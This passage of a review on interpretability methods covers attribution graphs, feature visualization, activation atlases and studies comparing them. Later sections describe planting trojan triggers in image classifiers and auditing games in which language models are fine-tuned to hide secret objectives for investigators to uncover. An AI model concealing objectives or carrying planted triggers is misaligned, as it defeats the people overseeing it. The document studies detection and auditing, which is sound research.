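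Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. The program takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each component so that they add up to 1. A component's influence on the output is then the sum over all paths, where each path counts as the product of its edges:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If a token has an edge of weight 0.1 to the output, and an edge of weight 0.5 to a component that has an edge of weight 0.4 to the output, its influence is 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.3. By default, the program keeps the nodes (components, tokens and error terms) that account for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the program uses absolute values, two strong paths count as important even if they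 cancel each other out.

Finally, researchers label the remaining components and group similar ones into supernodes. The supernodes make the graph readable, but researchers choose them by hand according to the mechanism they want to describe.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known graph comes from a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it might have memorised it from text that mentions Dallas and Austin together.

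The graph contains both routes. Components for Dallas activate a group of components for Texas, and the word "capital" activates another group that makes the name of some capital more likely. Both groups feed components that promote "Austin" in particular. The Dallas components also connect to "Austin" more directly, bypassing the Texas group.

To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues changed the components inside the original model. Suppressing the Texas group made "Austin" less likely. They then replaced the Texas activations with those of a California group, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the swap would not be expected to produce the capital of California if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

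Some successful interventions are less informative than others. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention stays fixed, the direct effect of one component on another is almost certain to match the graph, because both come from the same weights. If suppressing the Dallas component weakens the Texas component, that result is therefore only weak evidence for the graph. A more informative test is whether the effect continues through the later steps to the output.

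Addition allows a stricter check, because Ameisen and colleagues can measure each component on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the components for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the components for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91, so the first result may fit this explanation partly by chance.

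### How closely a graph matches the model

The replacement can agree with the model on one prompt but work differently, so Ameisen and colleagues removed components one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later components. The effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence computed from the graph.

They also made the same change in the replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They then diverged more with each layer, especially in size. A graph is therefore more reliable for a component's effects soon after it than for a long chain of effects.

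In the individual case studies, the researchers had more freedom than in these tests. They usually changed whole groups of components at once, and they tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to push a component to a negative multiple of its normal activation because setting it to zero had too little effect. When the small model completes the acronym DAG, for example, suppressing one group had only a minor effect on the answer until they changed the strength from −1 to −5. They suspect that their interventions only partly capture the mechanisms.

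Cross-layer transcoders can hide steps in a model's computation. When the small model completes an analogy with "Denmark", a graph from ordinary per-layer transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen components that pass the signal along. The cross-layer version merges them into components in the first layer. This shortens the graph (the average path for one prompt fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3), but if the model actually rebuilds the signal layer by layer, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

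### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is attention. A graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to the token it came from. In a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph attributes the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

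Error terms leave a second gap because they feed into other components but have no inputs of their own, so any explanation that reaches one stops there. In a request for malicious code with scrambled spelling, error terms made up almost everything at the scrambled words, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

Inactive components are missing too, for the same reason that b got no credit when the toy unit was off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, components for familiar names suppress components for being unable to answer. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the suppressed components would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

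Each graph also describes only one prompt. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a component active on all of them, but found none. The transcoder's weights give connections that hold for every prompt, but many of the largest join components that are never active together, so they have no effect. Weighting each connection by how often its two components are active together removes many of these connections, but it also removes those through which one component keeps another inactive.

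Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these are partial. A working explanation of the Dallas prompt is good evidence about how the model handles that prompt, but it doesn't show that the model answers most questions in ways a graph can display.

### Extensions and remaining disputes

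Much of the work since has made the method available to others. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that computes attribution graphs for any model with trained transcoders, displays them and runs interventions. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, published replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automated way to group components, which is otherwise done by hand. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

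Other researchers have extended the graphs beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that accepts images as well as text. Human experts then derive the final circuit from each pruned graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to FLUX.1, a diffusion model that generates images, and compares them with sparse autoencoders of the same design at three depths in both the image and text parts of the model. With the same number of active components, the transcoders were about as accurate as the autoencoders or slightly more accurate in all six cases, so making connections traceable did not reduce accuracy.

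Explaining attention is harder because an attention score is a product of a query and a key. The natural explanation is therefore a list of pairs of components, one from each token, with each pair's contribution. If 235 components are active on each token, a single head has 55,225 pairs. Ameisen and colleagues also expect that several heads often share one task, so studying them one at a time could mislead. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, cites later work that has begun to trace attention through these interactions between components.

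Researchers also disagree about whether transcoders are worth using. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones, and both did much better than neurons with their weaker activations removed. Arora and colleagues' results favour ordinary neurons. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so if people can interpret them equally well, using them removes one of the method's main gaps. The graph still leaves out attention, whichever units it contains.

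## Using the three methods together

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku are readable only because researchers described the components and grouped similar ones. Without those descriptions, a graph would show that one numbered component contributed 2.1 to another, which a reader couldn't interpret. In feature visualization, a generated image of a floppy ear shows what a channel responds to in general, but that channel may have had no effect on how the network classified a particular photograph. A large layer also has too many neurons for anyone to read an image and a contribution for each one.

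### The Labrador photograph

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines the methods step by step. At each position of the photograph, a program sorts the channels by activation and shows the image generated for each one. Olah and colleagues call this a semantic dictionary. They prefer images to words partly because some patterns, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, have no good name. For a network that processes audio, the entries would more naturally be sound clips.

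A semantic dictionary shows what the layer detected, but the most active channels aren't always the most important. Suppose four channels have these totals for the photograph of the puppy and the kitten:

| Generated image shows | Activation | Contribution to "Labrador retriever" |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 8 | 0.4 |
| Whiskers | 5 | −1.0 |
| Floppy ear | 3 | 1.5 |
| Dog snout | 2 | 1.2 |

The user then filters the channels by their contribution to the class, which puts the ear detector first and the snout detector second. When the user points to a channel, a heatmap shows where in the photograph it was active. The user can also compare two candidate classes to see which detectors contributed more to each.

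The article also extends the saliency map, which ordinarily covers only one class. It computes each position's contribution to all 1,000 classes, then uses dimensionality reduction to condense those 1,000 numbers enough to display on one map.

Even after filtering, studying all the channels that slightly affect the output would take hours. The last step therefore uses NMF to replace the channels with a few groups. The article's attribution rule is linear, so a group's contribution is the sum of its parts' contributions. A group that contains all the ear and snout activity contributes 2.7. If it also contains the whisker activity, it contributes 1.7, and the user can no longer see that the whiskers counted against the Labrador.

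### Activation atlases

These groups describe only one photograph. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, give an overview of a whole layer. The input is a million ImageNet photographs, and the output is a map of generated images with class labels:

1. Run each photograph through GoogLeNet and keep the activation vector at one random position.
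2. Arrange the vectors on a flat map with UMAP.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Generate an image for each average.
5. Average the vectors' contributions to each class, and label the cell with the class it supports most.

The map for mixed4c has regions for animal heads, fur, water, text and fruit. In early layers the class labels are fairly arbitrary, because a texture alone is weak evidence of the class. In mixed4d, the cells that contribute to "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water, and the window cells contribute even more to "streetcar".

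An atlas can also suggest mistakes the network will make. When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball. The same detector apparently responds to both the stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top class became "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

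Carter and colleagues then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs. About two in five photographs changed to the intended class, or about half when they used the best corner and size. This is good evidence for these readings, because the researchers found the weaknesses on the map before they tested them. It doesn't show how often such readings are right, and the researchers say many comparisons reveal no useful patch.

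The averages can mislead. If a cell contains the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), its image represents (2, 2), a mixture that neither photograph produced. The layout also depends on the UMAP settings and the grid size, and similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of different layers.

### One graph for each class

An atlas doesn't show how the detectors in one layer feed into those in the next. In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) address this with a system that produces a graph for each class from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. They call each one an attribution graph, a name Ameisen and colleagues later used for graphs of single prompts.

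For each photograph, Summit takes every channel's highest activation at any position and records the strongest channels in each layer, up to 3% of the layer's total. It also measures how much each channel adds to each channel in the next layer, and records the five largest contributors. Summit then counts how many photographs of the class each channel and connection was recorded for. PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages, uses these counts to select the most important channels. The user sees them as generated images joined by lines, along with dataset examples and a UMAP map of all the classes.

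The graph for "tench", a kind of fish, includes a channel for hands holding a fish, with inputs from channels for scales, people and fish. Hohman and colleagues say the prediction depends on this channel. The graph shows only that the channel is often among the most active for tench photographs, because its connections run only between neighbouring layers and none measures an effect on the tench logit. A channel can be very active and contribute little, like the fur channel in the table above. Summit also records only the largest contributions, so the graph leaves out evidence against the class. Covering the hands in some photographs would be a simple way to test whether the prediction depends on the channel.

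### An agent that plays a video game

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) applies all three methods to a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which an agent has to avoid enemies, buzzsaws and other hazards to reach a coin at the end of a level. The network takes a single 64 by 64 pixel frame and outputs a probability for each action, along with a value estimate, which is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level.

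Hilton's group first used integrated gradients to attribute the value estimate to the activations of a hidden layer. They then applied NMF to the attributions rather than the activations, separating the positive and negative parts. To label the components, they looked at the patches of game frames that activated each one most. They had also tried generating images, but got only clouds of colour, whatever regularization they used.

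The agent fails about one level in 200, and the group could usually work out why afterwards. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which has no memory, had moved too far in mid-air to avoid it. The group also used the components to explain two errors in the value estimate. It rose from 95% to 98% for one frame because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and it fell from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. The group picked these cases by hand and did not predict them in advance.

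Their edits to the network did test a prediction. If a component detects buzzsaws and the agent relies on it, removing the component should make the agent hit more buzzsaws without otherwise changing how it plays. For a component with direction v, the researchers multiplied the next layer's weights by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

This removes the part of every activation vector that lies along v. If v is (1, 0, 0), for example, the vector (3, 2, 1) becomes (0, 2, 1). The group tested each network on 10,000 levels:

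| Cause of failure | Original | Buzzsaw component removed | Left-moving enemy component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Both edits had the predicted effect. The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies may be due to enemies that changed direction. But the network also had other ways to detect buzzsaws besides the buzzsaw component. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the unedited agent failed on 32.20% of levels because of them. The buzzsaw edit caused only about 39% as many extra failures.

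The component for coins is harder to interpret. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The result is nearly the same, so the coin's contribution doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Other researchers later ran the same trained network in a version of the game with the coin in random places. The agent still went to the end of the level, and got the coin only if it happened to run into it.

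The components were also much easier to interpret in networks with more varied training. On average, two researchers judged about 20% of the components interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in networks trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suspect that diverse training produces interpretable features, but consider this "highly unproven".

### Components as a dictionary

Fel and colleagues give a common mathematical form to methods such as ACE and CRAFT, which first find components and then score their importance. They treat the first step, factorizing the activations, as dictionary learning, with the components as the dictionary. The second step is attribution, with the strengths of the components in place of pixels. If u is the list of strengths for one image, V is the table of components and g is the rest of the network, the class logit is

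y = g(u · Vᵀ)

A component's importance is then its contribution to y, which researchers can estimate with any attribution method. Besides the measures that ACE and CRAFT use, Fel and colleagues derive seven more from existing methods, including integrated gradients and occlusion.

The second step is necessary because a component can help to reconstruct the activations without affecting the output, such as grass in a photograph of a St Bernard. In the last layer before the output, the logit is a weighted sum, so each contribution is easy to calculate:

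| Component | Strength | Effect on the logit per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Coat | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Grass | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero all give the last column. Fel and colleagues prove that in this layer, these three methods and a fourth, RISE, get the best possible scores on three standard tests, including deletion. A plain gradient would rank the coat above the head, although deleting the head lowers the logit more.

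The proof applies to the reconstructed activations, not the original ones, so even exact contributions can leave out part of what determined the real logit.

Importance scores for single images also show how a network classifies different examples of one class. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important component in 90% of the images. When the most important component was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. It also misclassified an orange as a lemon because of the peel.

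### The same roles in newer systems

*SALVE* uses a sparse autoencoder to find components in the layer before the output of a ResNet-18 retrained to recognise ten classes. It then uses activation maximization to generate an image for each component, and Grad-FAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, to show where in a photograph the component is active. The image generated for a golf ball component had the ball's dimpled texture.

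Like Hilton's group, SALVE tests these readings by changing weights:

w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here w is a weight from a neuron to a class, c is the component's weight on that neuron, and α sets the strength of the edit. If w is 2 and c is 0.5, an α of 1 halves the weight and an α of 2 removes it. Suppressing the "church" component reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on the other classes. On a picture of a church and a golf ball, the same edit changed the answer from "church" to "golf ball".

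This is weaker evidence about how the network works than it may seem, because the components come from the layer just before the output and most classes have one dominant component. Suppressing the "church" component is therefore close to suppressing the answer "church". A component for towers, which responds to both churches and old petrol pumps, is more informative. Suppressing it lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy for churches, presumably because the network also recognises churches by features such as stained glass. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, more components were shared between classes and edits had larger side effects.

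In attribution graphs for language models, transcoder components serve as the dimensionality reduction, descriptions replace generated images, and the edges are attributions. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group the components into supernodes based on their descriptions. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, like the one about Dallas, this method found a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. But a wrong description may put a component in the wrong group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* points out that researchers often don't check automatic labels by intervening on the model, and it instead groups components by how they respond to a few test prompts.

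### How errors combine

A wrong label can make an explanation false even if the attribution is exact. Suppose a researcher labels a channel "floppy ear", but it actually responds to folds in any soft brown surface. The channel contributes 1.5 to the Labrador logit, and setting it to zero lowers the logit by 1.5. The network still may not have recognised the dog by its ears, because the folds could be in a blanket. Ablation can't reveal this mistake because it tests only the channel's effect on the logit.

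Errors also accumulate along a chain. Suppose each label and each contribution has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. An explanation with one unit and one contribution is then right 81% of the time. A chain of three units needs three labels and two contributions, and all five are right only 59% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since a unit with several meanings is likely to have both a poor label and a contribution that is hard to interpret.

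Selecting units by their estimated contribution adds a bias, because units whose contribution is overestimated, for example by activation times gradient, are more likely to rank near the top.

The best checks test a prediction that depends on both a component's label and its contribution. If the buzzsaw component had detected platforms instead, removing it would probably have caused falls rather than collisions with buzzsaws. The baseball patches were a similar test, and so was replacing the Texas components with California ones in the Dallas prompt.

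## Studies that compare the methods

Removing the buzzsaw component tested one explanation of one network but didn't show whether another method would have explained the network better. To compare methods, researchers have to give them the same task, which is difficult because researchers use them to answer different questions.

### How surveys classify the methods

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) sorts methods partly by scope. Local explanations cover one prediction, semi-local ones a group of similar inputs, and global ones the whole model. The survey also sorts methods by the form of the explanation, which can be a set of similar examples, an attribution, the meaning of a hidden unit or an if-then rule. Feature visualization counts as a global explanation of hidden units, while attribution is mostly local. Dimensionality reduction has no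 category of its own, and ACE, which clusters image segments before scoring them, appears under global attribution.

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, review over 300 works on the inner parts of networks and sort them by the part they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or layer representations. The survey includes feature visualization and gradient methods that score hidden neurons, but excludes methods that score pixels, even though both kinds of attribution can use the same calculation.

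The survey by Wan and colleagues comes closest to the threefold division, listing attribution, dimensionality reduction and generation side by side. However, they use "dimensionality reduction" for flat maps of many inputs, and their "generation" includes written explanations. They class all three as methods that find associations rather than intervene on the model. Activation patching fits this scheme badly, because it is a form of attribution that works by intervening.

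The threefold division sorts methods by question, so one family can contain methods of different scope. NMF on one photograph is local, CRAFT's components describe a class, and a sparse autoencoder describes a layer for all inputs, but all three regroup activations. The division also leaves out probing, which looks for a concept named in advance, and the influence of training examples. None of the three families can trace a floppy-ear detector back to the photographs that produced it. Influence functions, which Zhang and colleagues list under explanation by example, estimate how much a prediction would change if a particular training image had been missing.

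### Finding a planted trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested attribution and image generation on faults that they had planted themselves. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet with a few altered images or labels, so that it learned 12 trojans, four of each kind:

| Kind | Example of a trigger | Resulting class | Success rate |
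|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into the image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style | The image redrawn in the style of a jaguar picture | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Natural feature | A fork that happens to be in the image | Cicada | 30.8% |

Half of the patch and style trojans worked on only one class of image. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

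The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on the patch trojans only. Each method produced saliency maps for images that already contained the trigger. The researchers scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Across 100 images, in both the ResNet50 and an older network, VGG-19, only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector. Plain gradients and four other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

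This score can be too strict. The patch covers 8% of the image, and the network may recognise the emoji from a small part of it, such as the eyes. If only a quarter of the patch matters and a map marks exactly that quarter, its correlation with the mask is only 0.48. But the strictness of the score doesn't justify a method doing worse than an edge detector, which has no information about the network.

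The image-generating methods received no images with the trigger. The researchers gave them the network and the class that the trigger produced, which someone looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have. Seven existing methods took part:

- TABOR, which was designed to reconstruct triggers
- four versions of feature visualization, which targeted either the class's output unit or inner neurons and represented the image in one of two ways
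- adversarial patches, which are small images optimized to produce the class wherever someone pastes them
- robust feature-level adversaries, which are similar patches made by adjusting the activations of an image generator

Casper and colleagues added two variants of the last method. One fine-tunes the generator so that it produces many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches about 265,000 natural image patches for those that the network represents most similarly to the synthetic patches. It then keeps the ten that best fool the network.

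For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods were the two kinds of robust feature-level adversary, SNAFUE, and one version of feature visualization. That version targeted the output unit and used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position. With each of these methods, people chose correctly less than 50% of the time on average. TABOR and the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* showed no convincing success, and no method reliably revealed the style trojans. Another 100 people, who saw the images from all nine methods together, did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

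Images for inner neurons helped less than images for the output unit. To choose the neurons, the researchers doubled each one's activation on validation images and kept the ten that most increased the network's output for the target class. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger is usually spread over several neurons, and that many of the chosen ones detect other things. The selection method may also have contributed to the weaker result, since doubling the activation of a neuron that is inactive on ordinary images changes nothing.

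Casper and colleagues conclude that the generating methods achieve more with less information. These methods gave people some idea of triggers they hadn't been given, while most attribution methods struggled to locate a trigger that was visible in the input. The conclusion is reasonable for this task, but the two scores aren't comparable, because the researchers didn't test whether people could identify a trigger with the help of a saliency map. A multiple-choice test can also overstate how well a method works. The researchers suspect that TABOR's noise sometimes happened to resemble the right option more than the others.

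Finding a planted trigger is only one use of interpretability. Networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. Casper and colleagues don't regard failure on 12 trojans as strong evidence that a method is useless. SNAFUE was also tested on faults that nobody had planted, using nine published cases in which pasting a natural image into a photograph fooled an ImageNet classifier. Three of these came from the work on activation atlases. SNAFUE automatically found patches that worked for all nine.

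### Predicting what a classifier will do

Locating a trigger doesn't require anyone to understand the network's general behaviour. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether attribution helps people predict a classifier's output on new images. Their experiments involved 1,150 people recruited online:

1. A participant studies five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a saliency map for each.
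2. The participant predicts the classifier's answers for seven new images, without maps.
3. Both steps repeat twice with other images.

Hiding the maps during the test kept them from giving away the answer. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of what stands out to the eye in a picture, made without the classifier. Each method's utility is its group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, averaged over the three rounds.

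The experiment covered three situations. In one, a GoogLeNet distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, a network separated two families of leaves that differ in details such as their veins. In the third, a ResNet50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the two animal situations, the classifier was wrong on half of the images, so a participant who simply named the animal would do badly.

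| Maps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions for huskies and wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so for leaves, but no method did for foxes. After the last round on huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the answers correctly, compared with 63% for people without maps.

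Colin and colleagues also scored the methods with a deletion test. Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful and, if anything, were slightly less useful. A map can identify pixels that affect the output without helping a person learn anything about the classifier's rule.

The study's preferred explanation is close to an objection in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that saliency maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. People can infer the rule for huskies and wolves from highlighted snow, but they can't infer the rule for foxes when the ears are highlighted on both kinds. In support of this explanation, an automatic measure of visual similarity found that the highlighted regions of the two classes were most alike in the fox task. This evidence is suggestive, but the maps failed in only one task, and the tasks differed in other ways. With about 30 people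 per group, the study could also have missed a small benefit from the maps.

Components can add the missing information. CRAFT shows a separate map for each component, so in the astronaut photograph the "dirt" and the "ski trousers" each have their own. Fel and colleagues gave CRAFT the same kind of test and reported that it significantly improved people's predictions in two of the three situations.

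To draw these maps, CRAFT has to attribute a component's strength to pixels, but the strength is the solution of a fitting problem rather than the output of a formula. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) names implicit differentiation as the technique that makes this possible. It obtains the gradient from the condition that the best fit has to meet. For a single component v with a positive strength u, the remaining error must be at right angles to v:

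v · (a − u·v) = 0

If v is (2, 1, 0), this gives u = (2a₁ + a₂) / 5, so raising the first channel's activation by 1 raises the strength by 0.4. Ordinary gradients can then propagate the attribution from the channels back to the pixels.

### Finding circuits in language models

Researchers can compare methods for language models by intervening on the models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with fixed tasks and pairs of prompts. It separately evaluates how well methods find a circuit (the set of connections a model needs for a task) and how well they find where the model stores a particular variable.

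To test a circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from a second prompt that has a different answer. If m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every part has been replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, f is 6/8 = 0.75. The main score is the area between f and 1 as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so lower is better.

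| Method | Qwen 2.5, names | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | Llama 3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Similarity of vectors, no intervention | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

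In the names task, the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average across the benchmark, although plain attribution patching did slightly better on the science questions.

Surprisingly, exact patching of each connection did worse than attribution patching, which approximates it. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. It also measures each connection alone, so it can miss two that substitute for each other, but attribution patching has the same weakness. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, the best attribution method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 28% for exact patching and 44% for a random control.

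The score depends little on very small circuits. Because it is an area computed over the share of connections kept, a method whose circuits recover nothing until they include 1% of the model's connections loses only about 0.01. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough to read should check faithfulness at that size.

### Finding where a variable is stored

Mueller and colleagues also test directions in activation space by swapping the value of a variable. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. Replacing only the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 42 to 32. A method scores a point when its swap produces the expected answer. Other variables include the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question and the continent of a city.

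The benchmark compares three ways of dividing up a layer's activations: the layer's own dimensions, principal components and the components of published sparse autoencoders. In each case, a mask trained on labelled examples selects what to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead uses the labelled examples to learn new directions. The percentages are averages over layers:

| What the swap replaces | Gemma 2, position of the answer | Gemma 2, continent | Llama 3.1, carry |
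|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 76% | 75% | 54% |
| Layer dimensions | 63% | 66% | 47% |
| Principal components | 64% | 63% | 37% |
| Sparse autoencoder components | 54% | 64% | 38% |
| The whole vector | 43% | 48% | 35% |

DAS has an advantage because it optimizes its directions for this test. Comparing the other rows is fairer, and in those rows neither kind of component was generally better than the original dimensions. This agrees with the poor results of sparse autoencoders on probing and steering, two tasks that also start from known concepts. None of the methods found the carry convincingly, and the models may not use a carry.

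Mueller and colleagues call the original dimensions "neurons", but for most tasks they are dimensions of the residual stream. The result therefore doesn't support Arora and colleagues' case for MLP neurons. It also doesn't show that single dimensions are interpretable, because the mask can select many dimensions at once, and together they may represent a variable that none of them represents alone.

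Other teams later entered their own methods in a competition on the benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several circuit-finding methods and filtering out parts with unstable contributions both helped. Nonlinear methods located variables substantially better. Some variables may therefore not lie along straight directions, though a more flexible method can also fit the test more easily.

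### Helping an agent audit a model

A method that scores well in such tests may still not help anyone find a problem. Auditing games measure more directly whether it does. Researchers fine-tune a language model to have a hidden behaviour, such as a secret objective, and ask an investigator to discover it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that a tool's score is its uplift, which is how much better the same investigator does with the tool than without it. If an AI investigator finds 40 of 100 hidden behaviours alone and 46 with a sparse autoencoder, the uplift is 6 percentage points.

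*AuditBench* (2026) uses Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the investigator. Some of the investigator's tools, including sparse autoencoders, read or change the target model's activations. Others only vary how it prompts the target or samples its answers. This comparison is demanding for interpretability because a tool that reads activations has to help more than better prompting does.

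So far, the evidence for such a benefit is weak. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites work by Karvonen and colleagues in which current tools for reading a model's internals gave AI investigators no clear gains. Its example is activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. That finding doesn't cover every method in the three families. *Would this change your answer?* also warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the hidden behaviour into the model, and that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.

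### The three families side by side

No study has run all three families on one task, and a single ranking would mean little when their outputs differ so much. The most useful test for each one checks a prediction that its output allows:

| Family | Question | Output | Typical failure | Best available test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | What does this unit respond to? | Generated images or prompts, dataset examples, or a description | It fits the highest activations but not moderate ones, or misses one of several meanings | Predict the unit's response to new inputs, including moderate activations and deliberate counterexamples |
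| Attribution | What contributed to this result? | A score for each pixel, token, unit or connection | The score doesn't match the effect of a change, or shows where the evidence is but not what it is | Change the part and measure the effect, on a task with a known answer where possible |
| Dimensionality reduction | Which activations belong together? | Components and their strengths, or a map | The components change with the method or random seed, or miss what the network uses | Change a component and check for the predicted effect, then compare with neurons and with other seeds |
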